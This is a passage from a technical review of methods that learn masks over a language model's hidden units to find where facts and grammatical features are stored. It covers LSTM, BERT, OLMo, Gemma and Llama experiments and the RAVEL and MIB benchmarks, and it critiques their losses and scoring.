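An interchange intervention uses values that the network computed on another prompt, and the researcher can decide what to remove by choosing that prompt. Suppose the original prompt is "The capital of France is". Values from "The capital of Japan is" remove the information about France but keep the signal that the question is about a capital. Values from "The language of France is" remove that signal but keep the information about France, while a constant removes both.

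Li and Janson see the replacement's dependence on the original prompt as a weakness, because the replacement may preserve useful information. When looking for the units behind a single fact, this seems to me closer to an advantage, since the aim is to leave most of the computation unchanged.

 

The method needs prompts that line up token by token. Li and Janson warn that suitable pairs are hard or impossible to construct for some behaviours, but facts are one of the easier cases because swapping the subject is often enough. When Elhelo and colleagues replace "France" with placeholder letters, they repeat the placeholder until it has as many tokens as the original name. Even when the prompts line up, copying 50 of 4,096 dimensions from the prompt about Japan leaves a vector that is partly about France and partly about Japan, which could cause spoofing.

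### Five units for the number of a verb

The sparse-interventions study by De Cao and colleagues was an early success for masks over hidden units. They learned the replacement values together with the mask, and applied the method to an LSTM with two layers of 650 hidden units, 1,300 in total. The LSTM read a sentence one word at a time, carrying its state forward, and was trained on about 80 million tokens of English Wikipedia.

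De Cao and colleagues looked for units that control a verb's number or a pronoun's gender. In the number agreement task, the intervention had to switch a verb from singular to plural or back. They used 11,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, all generated from fixed patterns and short word lists. In the gender bias task, the intervention had to switch the pronoun in sentences of the form "The [occupation] [verb] because [he/she]". They used 2,673 sentences for training and 200 for testing.

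The altered state is again $(1-m)\odot h + m\odot b$, and each direction of change, such as singular to plural, has its own learned $b$. The single-step version intervenes only at the subject of the sentence. The every-step version applies the same mask and replacements at every token before the word to be changed.

Training minimizes the probability ratio $p(d)/p(t)$, where $d$ is the word the intact model rates as more probable and $t$ is the alternative. If the intact model gives "admire" a probability of 0.3 and "admires" 0.1, the ratio is 3. If the intervention changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.5 and "admires" becomes the more probable word. The success rate is the share of test sentences with a ratio below 1 after the intervention.

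To protect other predictions, the loss has a second term:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_O(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_I(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Here it compares the original model's prediction $p_O$ with the altered model's prediction $p_I$ at each of the $T$ positions in a sentence. The success rates and unit counts below come from training with this term.

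| Task and version | Success | Units | KL with the term | KL without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, single-step | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Number, every-step | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.208 |
| Gender, single-step | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Gender, every-step | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.104 |

Changing about five of the 1,300 units at a single word was usually enough to flip the verb. The result also held for five new copies of the LSTM trained from different random starting weights, where the single-step version averaged 88.7% with 4.7 units.

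The KL values here come from the study's results table, because its running text appears to quote the gender values for number agreement, which makes the protective term look less important than it was. In the every-step version for number agreement, the term cut the divergence by almost two thirds and lowered success by only half a percentage point. Without it, the intervention did disturb other predictions. De Cao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the term had little effect, and they take this as a sign that the units are specialized. The training sentences also come from templates, so a low divergence on them is weak evidence about ordinary text.

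In the speed comparison, training with hard concrete gates took half an hour and reached 92.3% accuracy with 4.3 units. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours with the same size setting and reached 87.6% with 6 units. With a looser setting, it took 5.2 hours and reached 100% with 20 units. REINFORCE was slower and used more units in both runs, but it was not always less accurate, contrary to the study's text.

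### Which units came back

De Cao and colleagues ran the every-step search for number agreement 25 times. Units 79, 498 and 776 appeared in every run, while units 630, 988 and 224 appeared in 56%, 44% and 32% of runs. The earlier study that switched units off one at a time had already found units 776 and 988. Finding the same three units in every run is good evidence that the search isn't picking units at random, but the other three vary between runs, so a single run doesn't give a unique answer.

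The choice of token also changed which units the method found. In ten single-step runs, units 79, 93, 498 and 630 appeared every time, and unit 776 never did. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the units found at the subject start a memory of its grammatical number, which the network then keeps elsewhere. If so, unit 776 may be part of that memory. For gender, the only unit that both versions found was 456.

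Li and Janson train a replacement constant to do as little damage as possible, but De Cao and colleagues train $b$ to flip the answer. An LSTM's hidden units can only take values between −1 and 1, and many of the learned replacements are at those limits. In the single-step search for "he", all ten units that appeared in any run had replacements of 1.00 or −1.00. These experiments show that setting a few units to extreme values can control the word, but not that the network depends on those units when it runs unmodified.

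### From one grammatical feature to thousands of facts

De Cao and colleagues expect their technique to apply easily to transformers. The formulas do carry over, but the result for grammatical number may not extend to facts. Grammatical number has two values and matters in almost every English sentence, so it makes sense for a network to dedicate a few units to it. The capital of France matters in very few sentences, and the network has to store it alongside thousands of other facts, so individual facts may not have units of their own.

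There is also much less data for each fact. The LSTM search could use 11,000 sentences that all depended on the same feature, while Elhelo and colleagues train each mask on five paraphrases of the target question. A learned $b$ that makes many different verbs plural probably represents something general about grammatical number. Learning $b$ from five prompts is riskier, because it may turn "Paris" into "Rome" by inserting "Rome" into the network, regardless of where the fact was stored. For a single fact, it is safer to use a constant trained to do little damage or a value from another prompt.

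The architecture also matters. An LSTM can use an earlier word only through the state it carries forward, so an intervention on that state leaves few other routes for the information. In a transformer, attention can read from the token "France" in many layers, so an intervention at one layer and token may leave other routes open. Even for number agreement, Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their test was more demanding because they replaced everything outside the set, but the gap between 200 neurons and five units is still large.

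### Masking weights and masking units in BERT

Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) directly compared weight masks and unit masks in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*. They used BERT, a Google transformer that turns text into vectors, and kept its weights frozen. They wanted to separate two properties of a text, such as whether a film review is positive and whether the film is a drama or horror. They learned one mask for each property in the last six layers. In their notation, a 1 keeps a weight or unit and a 0 removes it.

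The two properties were strongly linked in the training data, where 85% of the drama reviews were positive, compared with 15% of the horror reviews. They were independent in the test data. After training, Zhang and colleagues froze the masked network and trained a small classifier to recover the property that the mask was supposed to exclude. They used the term "leakage" for the classifier's accuracy, which would be 50% with guessing.

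| Property to keep / property to exclude | Method | Accuracy on property to keep | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment / genre | BERT without masks | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| | Weight masks | 88.0% | 72.0% |
| | Unit masks | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Toxicity / author's race | BERT without masks | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| | Weight masks | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| | Unit masks | 71.4% | 63.5% |

The toxicity task used tweets with the author's self-reported race. In both tasks, the two kinds of mask kept the wanted property about equally well, but weight masks excluded more of the unwanted one. The same was true when Zhang and colleagues swapped the roles of sentiment and genre, with leakage of 73.0% for weight masks and 79.0% for unit masks.

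A likely reason is that weight masks have far more freedom. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights to mask but only 768 input units. If one unit carries both sentiment and genre, only a weight mask can separate them. But that freedom also gives the optimizer more ways to produce the required behavior without finding a separation that already existed in the original network.

Unit masks removed much of the information about race, so their weak result on genre isn't a general rule. Still, their 79.0% leakage on genre is close to the unmasked network's 81.5%, and even weight masks left genre easy to recover. Leakage measures what a new classifier can extract from the vectors, which may include information that BERT would never use. For a single fact, it is more relevant to test whether the model's own answers change, and the loss has to specify which answers should change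 and which should stay the same.

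## Writing the loss for a single fact

Elhelo and colleagues define a loss with four terms for a single fact. Each mask covers one fact in one question format, and an entry of 0 selects a unit. Straight-through gates keep the entries binary whenever the model runs.

$$L(m) = L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + 10\,L_{\text{spar}}$$

The first three terms measure necessity, sufficiency and specificity as squared differences between probabilities, averaged over paraphrases of the question. $p(f,t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to the first token of the right answer for fact $f$ in format $t$, and $p_m(f,t)$ is the same probability with the selected units set to zero. The target fact and format are $f^*$ and $t^*$.

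### Removing the answer and bringing it back

The necessity term pushes the answer's probability down to chance:

$$L_{\text{nec}} = \big(p_m(f^*,t^*) - \tau\big)^2$$

The chance level $\tau$ is 0 for a generated answer, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. If the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 on an open question, the term starts at 0.81 and falls to 0.01 when the probability drops to 0.1. For multiple choice, the target is chance rather than 0, because a model that always avoids the right option still encodes which one it is.

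A mask could also reach 0.25 by damaging the model so badly that it often outputs something other than an option number. To prevent this, Elhelo and colleagues add a second squared difference that pulls the combined probability of the wrong options towards 0.75. The loss for open questions has no such term, so a mask can lower the necessity term equally well by making the model answer "Rome" or output gibberish.

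Without the necessity term, a mask could select units that can restore the fact but that the model doesn't need. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, report this problem with circuits, the subnetworks that earlier methods had identified as responsible for a task. After they removed such a circuit, the rest of the model could still do the task adequately. Their method therefore trains masks so that the circuit alone reproduces the model's answer and the rest of the network can only guess.

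The sufficiency term uses the corrupted prompt, in which placeholder letters stand in for "France". If $\tilde p_m$ is the probability of the right answer once the selected units have their values from the intact prompt, the term is

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \big(\tilde p_m(f^*,t^*) - p(f^*,t^*)\big)^2$$

The placeholder comes from a pool of 16 strings: the letters x, y, z and w, each in upper and lower case, with and without a leading space. Training draws a new one for each prompt at every step, which should keep the mask from depending on a particular placeholder.

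Without the sufficiency term, a mask could achieve a low loss by selecting units that carry no information about France, because zeroing them might disrupt the computation enough for "Rome" to score higher than "Paris" on the training prompts. Copying those units' values into the corrupted prompt wouldn't restore "Paris", so the sufficiency term penalizes the mask for selecting them.

This is a fairly weak form of sufficiency, because everything outside the mask still runs on the corrupted prompt, which contains all of the question except the country's name. Yu and colleagues set a harder test by deleting everything outside the circuit. The mask has no separate entries for token positions, so the copied values presumably include those at the end of the prompt. A late neuron that only raises the score of "Paris" there could help a mask pass, even if the model looked up the fact somewhere else.

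### Protecting other answers

The specificity term keeps two groups of answers where they were:

$$L_{\text{spec}}^{\text{nec}} = \mathbb{E}_{f' \neq f^*}\Big[\big(p_m(f',t^*) - p(f',t^*)\big)^2\Big] + \sum_{t' \neq t^*}\big(p_m(f^*,t') - p(f^*,t')\big)^2$$

The first part covers other facts in the same format, such as the open question about the capital of Japan. The second covers the same fact in other formats, such as the multiple-choice question about Paris. Patching has a matching pair of terms. If the researchers blank out "Japan" and restore only the selected units, the model should still fail to answer "Tokyo". This penalizes selecting units that encode whichever country the prompt mentions.

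Without specificity, any unit the model needs for open questions would be a good choice, including an attention head that carries every country's capital to the end of the prompt.

The two parts don't have equal weight, because the loss averages over other facts but sums over other formats. For capitals in the smallest model, about 16 other countries are available for training. Suppose a mask cuts the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.9 to 0.1 and harms no other country. The squared difference is 0.64, which averaging reduces to 0.04. The same cut to the multiple-choice version of Paris adds the full 0.64. Since removing "Paris" can lower the necessity term by 0.81, a mask that badly damages one neighbouring fact can still have a low loss.

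### Keeping the mask small

The last term counts the selected heads and neurons, each as a share of its kind:

$$L_{\text{spar}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\lVert 1-m_H\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|N|}\lVert 1-m_N\rVert_1$$

Here $H$ is the set of heads and $N$ the set of neurons. A weight of 10 doesn't guarantee a small mask, because selecting 1% of all neurons adds only 0.1 to the loss. If the necessity and sufficiency terms both start at 0.81 and a mask brings them to zero, their combined drop of 1.62 would offset the penalty for selecting about 16% of the model's neurons.

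Even with a small weight, the sparsity term can remove units that do nothing. Elhelo and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry's step by the size of its recent gradients. A mask entry that affects only the sparsity term therefore takes nearly full-sized steps, however small its penalty is. Without the sparsity term, that entry would not move, and the mask could end up full of units that have no connection to France.

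### What happened when a study removed terms

Elhelo and colleagues don't report testing their loss with a term left out, but Bayazit and colleagues, whose framework they adapted, did this for their own loss. They masked weights in the upper half of GPT-2 models, and whole neurons in a second version, to suppress small groups of facts such as "A chart is a map". Their suppression term pushes the model to give every token in the vocabulary equal probability, which is more destructive than lowering the probability of one answer. Two other terms keep the model's predictions steady on other facts and on Wikipedia text, and a fourth keeps the mask small. The table gives the average change in perplexity after the selected weights are removed from GPT-2-small, for three groups of facts.

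| Term left out | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Suppression | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Other facts | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia text | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the protection for other facts, the mask damaged factual recall in general (second column), which accounts for the apparently huge improvement in the first column. Perplexity on Wikipedia barely changed in that run, so testing only on ordinary text would not have revealed the damage. Without the sparsity term, the search found nothing sparser than its starting point. Bayazit and colleagues also tried training a subnetwork only to express the target facts, which is close to a pure sufficiency loss. Removing that subnetwork suppressed those facts but also harmed others.

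The newer loss has no term for ordinary text, so it protects language ability only to the extent that the model needs that ability to answer the other questions.

### The 2026 experiment

Elhelo and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models: OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B from Google. The facts cover five relations: a country's capital, its official language, the country of a landmark, the city of a company's headquarters, and the instrument a musician plays.

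Every relation has five question formats. The model answers an open question, fills in a blank, chooses among four options, identifies which of two options is wrong, or judges whether a statement is true. Three relations also have a two-step format, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a given landmark.

A fact qualified only if the model's accuracy on it was at least 0.75 in every format where the model generates the answer, and at least 0.85 in every format where it chooses or verifies the answer. The results therefore describe facts the models reliably get right. Across the three smaller models, the researchers trained masks for 437 facts, which took about five GPU hours per fact.

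Each format had ten paraphrases. They discarded the three on which the model did worst, trained on five and kept two for evaluation. For each target fact, they drew a new split of the relation's other facts, with 75% for training and 25% for evaluation. They trained each fact's masks in random order and barred each mask from using units that an earlier one had selected, so a fact's masks for different formats share no units.

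They count an answer as correct if the model's most probable token matches the first token of the right answer. They also accept differences in spacing and capitalization, and answers that appear within three tokens, such as "Hmm, Paris". They need this tolerance because the loss depends on only one token, so a mask could lower it by shifting probability from "Paris" to "paris" without removing any knowledge.

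With two evaluation paraphrases, the accuracy for one fact on an open question can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the results are meaningful only as averages over many facts. The drops of 29% to 89% for official languages, with changes of at most 8% elsewhere, are averages over 22 facts in OLMo-2-7B.

For sufficiency, the researchers measured how much of the accuracy lost to the placeholder came back:

$$R = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{A_0 - A_1}$$

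Here $R$ is the recovery, $A_0$ is the accuracy on the intact prompt, $A_1$ is the accuracy with the placeholder, and $A_2$ is the accuracy once the selected units have their intact values back.

In the same model and relation, recovery on the target was between 69% and 102%. A value above 100% means the patched model did better than the intact one. Recovery was small for other facts and formats.

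These are good results for a method that learns from five prompts, but the low end of the necessity range is weak, because after a drop of 29% the model still gives the right answer most of the time. Across models and relations, the drops were generally largest when the model had to generate an answer and smallest when it had to pick the wrong option.

The true-or-false format is easier to pass than it looks because the researchers train and test the mask only on true statements about the target fact. A mask that makes the model answer "False" to every statement about the language of France would count as a success.

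The 27-billion-parameter model gave a similar pattern on capitals and official languages, with 21 facts each. Drops on the target ranged from 10% to 93%, and nothing else changed by more than 2%. Recovery was 49% to 100% on the target and at most 17% elsewhere, except that patching the units for the fill-in-the-blank question about official languages also recovered 45% of the accuracy on the open question. The sparsity weight for this model was 100 instead of 10, which may explain both the weaker drops on the target and the lower damage elsewhere, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

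Elhelo and colleagues take the results as evidence that models store a fact separately for each format, although step-by-step reasoning recovers much of the lost accuracy.

### Mask sizes and random controls

The study doesn't report how many units the masks select, which is a serious gap for a method meant to find a small set. A side experiment allows only a rough estimate. When the researchers retrained the masks and allowed them to share units, the neurons for two formats of the same fact overlapped by 5% on average, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either mask. Random sets from the same layers overlapped by 0.4%.

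Two random sets that each contain a small share $d$ of all neurons overlap by about $d/2$ on this measure, and by more if both concentrate in the same layers. So if the random sets matched the masks in size, a typical mask contained at most about 0.8% of the neurons. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, that would be up to about 3,700 neurons for one fact in one format. In Gemma-2-9B, these retrained masks contained no attention heads.

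The main results also lack a random control. Elhelo and colleagues used random sets only to measure overlap. They didn't report how far accuracy falls after removing a random set of the same size, and they didn't run the search in a network with random weights.

Bayazit and colleagues compared their masks with random ones of the same sparsity in each module. On facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, removing the learned weight masks raised perplexity on the target by 591, against 24 for random masks. For neuron masks, the figures were 716 and 24. But the learned neuron masks were not specific to the target, since removing them also raised perplexity on other facts by 22, against 8 for random neurons.

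*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) extends this kind of control by comparing five attention heads in GPT-2-small, chosen for their effect on a copying task, with 1,000 random draws and 1,000 draws matched by layer. On held-out data, the chosen heads had a clearly larger effect than either control (p = 0.001 for both). The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task was much weaker (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a repeat). A random control can therefore show that a set of units matters for a task without showing that it matters more for that task than for others.

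I expect that masking a random 0.8% of neurons would do little harm, so the large drops for open questions are probably not due just to the number of neurons masked. The lack of a random-mask control matters more for the formats with drops of 10% or 29%.

### One number for removal and damage

To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues combine the effect on the target with the damage elsewhere in an entanglement score:

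$$\text{Ent}(f,t) = \frac{1}{3}\Big[(1-\Delta_{\text{target}}) + \overline{\Delta}_{\text{facts}} + \overline{\Delta}_{\text{formats}}\Big]$$

$\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the relative drop in accuracy on the target. The other two terms are the average relative changes in accuracy on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. Both count gains as well as losses. Before computing these changes, the researchers correct for chance by replacing each accuracy $a$ with $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is its chance level. A score of 0 means complete removal with no side effects.

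Suppose a mask for the open question about Paris lowers accuracy on the target from 1 to 0.5, so $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is 0.5. Accuracy on one of five other capitals also falls from 1 to 0.5 and the rest don't change, so the average drop is 0.1. Among four other formats, accuracy changes only on the one that asks for the wrong option, where it falls from 1 to 0.75. Chance is 0.5 for that format, so its adjusted accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, and the average drop over the four formats is 0.125. The score is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.24.

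Across three models and five relations, the mean score was 0.21 for formats where the model chooses or verifies an answer and 0.11 for those where it generates one. True-or-false questions had the highest mean, at 0.25, followed by questions that ask the model to pick the wrong option, at 0.24. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.15 and open questions 0.12.

The scale makes these numbers look better than they are. A mask that selects nothing has no side effects and no effect on the target, so it scores 0.33. The worst result in the study, 0.32 for picking the wrong option in questions about musicians' instruments, is barely better than that.

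The formula also gives a lower limit for the average drop on the target, because side effects can't be negative. A mean of 0.11 implies that the masks removed at least 67% of the accuracy above chance, and a mean of 0.21 implies at least 37%. A high score can therefore mean that a mask damaged other answers or that it failed to remove its target. The small drops for choosing and verifying suggest that failure to remove the target contributes a good deal, although the name "entanglement" suggests damage to other answers.

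### Other attributes of the same subject

The specificity term covers other subjects of the same relation and other formats of the same fact. It has no general component for other attributes of the same subject, such as France's official language or currency when the target is its capital.

The closest test comes from the two-step questions. When the target is a country's capital, the training data also include questions about the official language of the country that contains a certain landmark, and the answers should stay the same. When the target is the official language, the two-step questions ask about the capital instead. Elhelo and colleagues added these questions to make sure that a mask doesn't disrupt the step from landmark to country. The questions also check a second attribute of France, but the prompt never contains the word "France". A neuron that responds to that word could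 be essential for the direct question about the language and irrelevant to the question about the landmark. There is no such test for companies and musicians.

Experiments on single neurons make this a realistic worry. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes one neuron in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that helps recall facts about Barack Obama. Multiplying its value by −3 cut the normalized recall score for Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump was still 0.996. Of 200 candidate neurons, one per entity, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss. If we searched for the units behind Obama's birthplace and checked only the birthplaces of other people, we wouldn't see that the neuron also affects his other attributes.

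The term for other formats gives some indirect protection against selecting neurons that affect all facts about France. Such a neuron should also affect the multiple-choice question about France's capital, and the loss penalizes that. But the term would not penalize a neuron that affects facts about France only when the question is open-ended.

Bayazit and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they removed from their control facts every triplet that shares an entity with a target, and those are the closest neighbours. The missing test would be easy to run for the newer masks. The study already has questions about both capitals and official languages, so it would only require running the direct language questions with the capital masks in place.

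## How much masks disturb related facts

The RAVEL benchmark by Huang and colleagues can test a mask for one attribute, such as the continent of a city. As the model answers a question about Paris, the test replaces the selected units' values at the last token of "Paris" with their values at the last token of "Tokyo" in a text such as "Tokyo is a large city".

| Question about Paris | Intact answer | Answer that counts as success |
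|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | French |
| Country | France | France |

A mask that passes the test makes the model place Paris in both France and Asia. This contradiction is intentional, because the test measures whether the network stores the continent separately from the country. If the vector at "Paris" stored only the country, and later layers worked out the continent from it, no mask at that token could pass.

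Each mask covers one attribute for all entities of a type, unlike the masks of Elhelo and colleagues, which each target one fact. The same continent mask has to work for Paris, Toronto and Beijing, so RAVEL tests whether continents can be separated from languages, but not whether the continent of Paris can be separated from that of Rome.

The benchmark has five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), with four to six attributes each. Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities that Llama2-7B reliably answers questions about. They ran every method twice, testing it once on entities left out of training and once on prompt wordings left out of training.

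### Cause, Iso and the score for doing nothing

Let $E$ be the entity in the question and $E'$ the entity that supplies the new values. For a mask that targets attribute $A$, one of $n$ attributes, the two scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P\big(\text{answer about } A \text{ becomes } A_{E'}\big)$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} P\big(\text{answer about } A^* \text{ stays } A^*_{E}\big)$$

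Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that get the new answer. Iso is the share of questions about other attributes that keep the old answer. The benchmark's overall score is the average of Cause and Iso.

The average of Cause and Iso is easy to misread because very different masks can score about 50%. A mask that selects no units never changes the continent, so its Cause is 0%. It also changes nothing else, so its Iso is 100% if the model's original answers are correct. A mask that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would have a Cause of 100% and an Iso of 0%. A mask that randomly changed either everything or nothing on each question would also average 50%. Llama2-7B's original answers are right 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of entity, so a mask that selects no units scores about 47% to 49% in practice.

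Scores can fall well below 50% because an answer that is neither the old value nor the new one counts as a failure. If the intervention makes the model place Paris in Africa and say that its people speak Arabic, the mask fails on both Cause and Iso.

Iso also counts changes that follow from the new answer as damage. For example, if a country mask changes the answer for Paris's country to Japan, a change in its continent to Asia counts as damage. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some attributes.

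### Training a mask to change one attribute

Huang and colleagues learn their masks with differential binary masking (DBM), the method with sigmoid gates and a falling temperature. A gate of 1 takes the unit's value from the prompt about Tokyo. With $a$ for the units' scores and $\hat h$ for the altered vector, the loss rewards the new answer and penalizes large masks:

$$L_{\text{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{answer about } A \text{ with } \hat h,\; A_{E'}\big) + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

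CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability. The study's printed formula penalizes the scores. A score of 0 gives a gate of one half, so this penalty pulls gates toward one half instead of closing them. Anyone reimplementing the method should probably penalize the gate values instead.

Nothing in this loss protects the other attributes. A mask that turned Paris into Tokyo completely would do very well, except for the cost of its size. The multi-task version adds a term for each of them:

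$$L = L_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathrm{CE}\big(\text{answer about } A^* \text{ with } \hat h,\; A^*_{E}\big)$$

Huang and colleagues found that dropping the size penalty usually worked better with this term in place, because selecting fewer units is already a good way to avoid changing other answers.

Like the specificity term of Elhelo and colleagues, the new term is an average, so it can stay high even when a mask damages one attribute. A city has six attributes, so a country mask that always changes the language but leaves the other four unchanged still has an Iso of 80%.

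### Results on Llama2-7B

The masks cover the 4,096 residual-stream dimensions at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. The study compares the masks with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotated subspace instead of a set of units, and with a swap of the whole vector. The Cause and Iso columns below are averages over the five entity types, calculated from the study's appendix. All values are percentages.

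| Method | Cause, new entities | Iso, new entities | Score, new entities | Cause, new prompts | Iso, new prompts | Score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

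Both kinds of mask score only a few points more than a mask that does nothing. On new entities, they change the target attribute less than half the time and disturb about four in ten answers about other attributes. Multi-task DAS scores best, even though it changes the target least often on new entities, because it leaves so many answers about other attributes unchanged.

Two opposite failures can also have similar averages. For the birth year of new Nobel laureates, the DBM mask had a Cause of 0.3% and an Iso of 98.6%, so it did almost nothing. For the past tense of new verbs, it had a Cause of 88.7% and an Iso of 16.3%, so it came close to replacing the whole verb. The averages are 49% and 53%. Huang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the highest average on a development set. Because doing nothing and replacing everything both average 50%, this rule will sometimes select a mask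 close to one of them. The verbs may also be hard for any method, because the past tense, pronunciation and definition all depend on which verb it is.

Cities give a clearer picture, because the masks found some middle ground there. These are the scores on new cities:

| Attribute | DBM Cause | DBM Iso | Multi-task Cause | Multi-task Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 72.6 |
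| Country | 70.6 | 44.8 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| Language | 54.3 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| Latitude | 59.8 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 59.1 |
| Longitude | 57.0 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| Time zone | 54.0 | 72.2 | 56.4 | 75.7 |
| Average | 61.0 | 52.6 | 59.9 | 63.8 |

Protecting the other attributes during training raised Iso by 11 points and lowered Cause by about one point, but the multi-task masks still disturbed 36% of the other answers. Multi-task DAS had nearly the same Cause on cities, 57.1%, and disturbed only 10%. This is the fairest comparison between the two methods because they changed the target about equally often. It suggests that much of the damage comes from having to select whole hidden units rather than from an unavoidable link between the attributes.

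Masks did best on gender. On new Nobel laureates, the DBM mask changed the laureate's gender 71.7% of the time and kept 92.6% of other answers, close to multi-task DAS at 78.0% and 93.4%. Test pairs with equal values seem to be rare, since a nearly empty mask for object size, which has four possible values, had a Cause of only 2%. Pairs of laureates who already share a gender therefore probably account for few of these successes, even though gender has so few possible values. The gender result fits what De Cao and colleagues found for the gender of pronouns in their LSTM.

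### Larger masks and inseparable pairs

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the selected set from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger sets generally had a higher Cause and a lower Iso, as expected, since copying more of Tokyo's vector transfers more of all the network's information about Tokyo. If a researcher scores a method at only one mask size, the choice of size can therefore make the method look precise or powerful.

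How much a mask disturbs related facts also depends on the layer. In the first few layers, multi-task DAS found features that didn't carry over to new cities. At layer 8, the Cause score for a city's country was already fairly high, but the Iso score was only about 50%, and it rose to 80% by layer 16. A mask placed too early may therefore disturb other attributes that the network would have separated a few layers later.

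All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating two pairs of attributes: country from language, and latitude from longitude. Changing one tended to change the other, even when the loss penalized it. Language and continent were separable. Country and language may be hard to separate because they go together in the world, so training does little to pull them apart. That wouldn't explain latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as only weakly correlated. Both answers are numbers of degrees, however, so the network may use the same hidden units to produce them.

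Agreement among five methods is good evidence that the difficulty lies in the network and not in one training objective. But all five intervene on one vector at a time and look for single units or linear directions. If the network separates latitude from longitude at another token or in a nonlinear way, all five could miss it.

Some overlap comes from the wording of the answers. Many time zone names begin with the continent, such as "Asia/Shanghai". An intervention that makes the model more likely to output "Asia" can therefore change its answer about the time zone without altering any separate record of the time zone.

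### The same test on newer models

*MIB* repeats part of the test on Google's Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the continent, country and language of cities. It searches every layer at the city's last token and the prompt's last token. Half of the questions are about the target attribute, and their answers should change. The answers to the other half should stay the same. The score is the share of correct outcomes, so it is again an average of Cause and Iso, and doing nothing again scores about 50%.

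The benchmark also uses the initials DBM, but for "desiderata-based masking". Its masks are trained on both kinds of question, which makes them closer to RAVEL's multi-task version. The table gives the result at the best layer, in percent.

| Model | Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| | DBM | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| | DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |
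| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| | DBM | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| | DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |

Masks did better here than in RAVEL. The mask came within three points of DAS for continents on Llama 3.1 8B and within two for countries on Gemma-2. Since neither Cause nor Iso can exceed 100%, a score of 80% means that both were at least 60%, so the continent mask on Llama 3.1 8B must have largely separated the continent from the other attributes. We can infer very little about the language mask on Gemma-2 in this way, because its score of 58% is compatible with a Cause as low as 16%. Swapping the whole vector also did almost as well as that mask.

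Reporting only the best layer slightly raises every method's score. Averaged over layers, the masks score 53% to 68%. But *MIB* presents these results as baselines and did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so better-tuned masks could score higher.

Masks also do about as well as DAS on a few tasks that don't involve related facts. In the sentences about Mary and John, *MIB* looks for the attention-head outputs that encode which name comes first. The error, which is how far the model's behaviour after the intervention is from the predicted behaviour, was 2.22 for masks, 2.20 for DAS and 2.45 for whole heads. In grade-school science questions with four options, *MIB* looks for where the model encodes the position of the right option. In Llama 3.1 8B, masks scored 82% on this task, DAS 84% and the whole vector 72%.

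Masks scored 99% or 100% when the target was the answer token on the same science questions. Swapping the whole vector also scored 100%, so at the best layer the masks had nothing left to separate, which makes their high scores less meaningful.

### Masks over learned features

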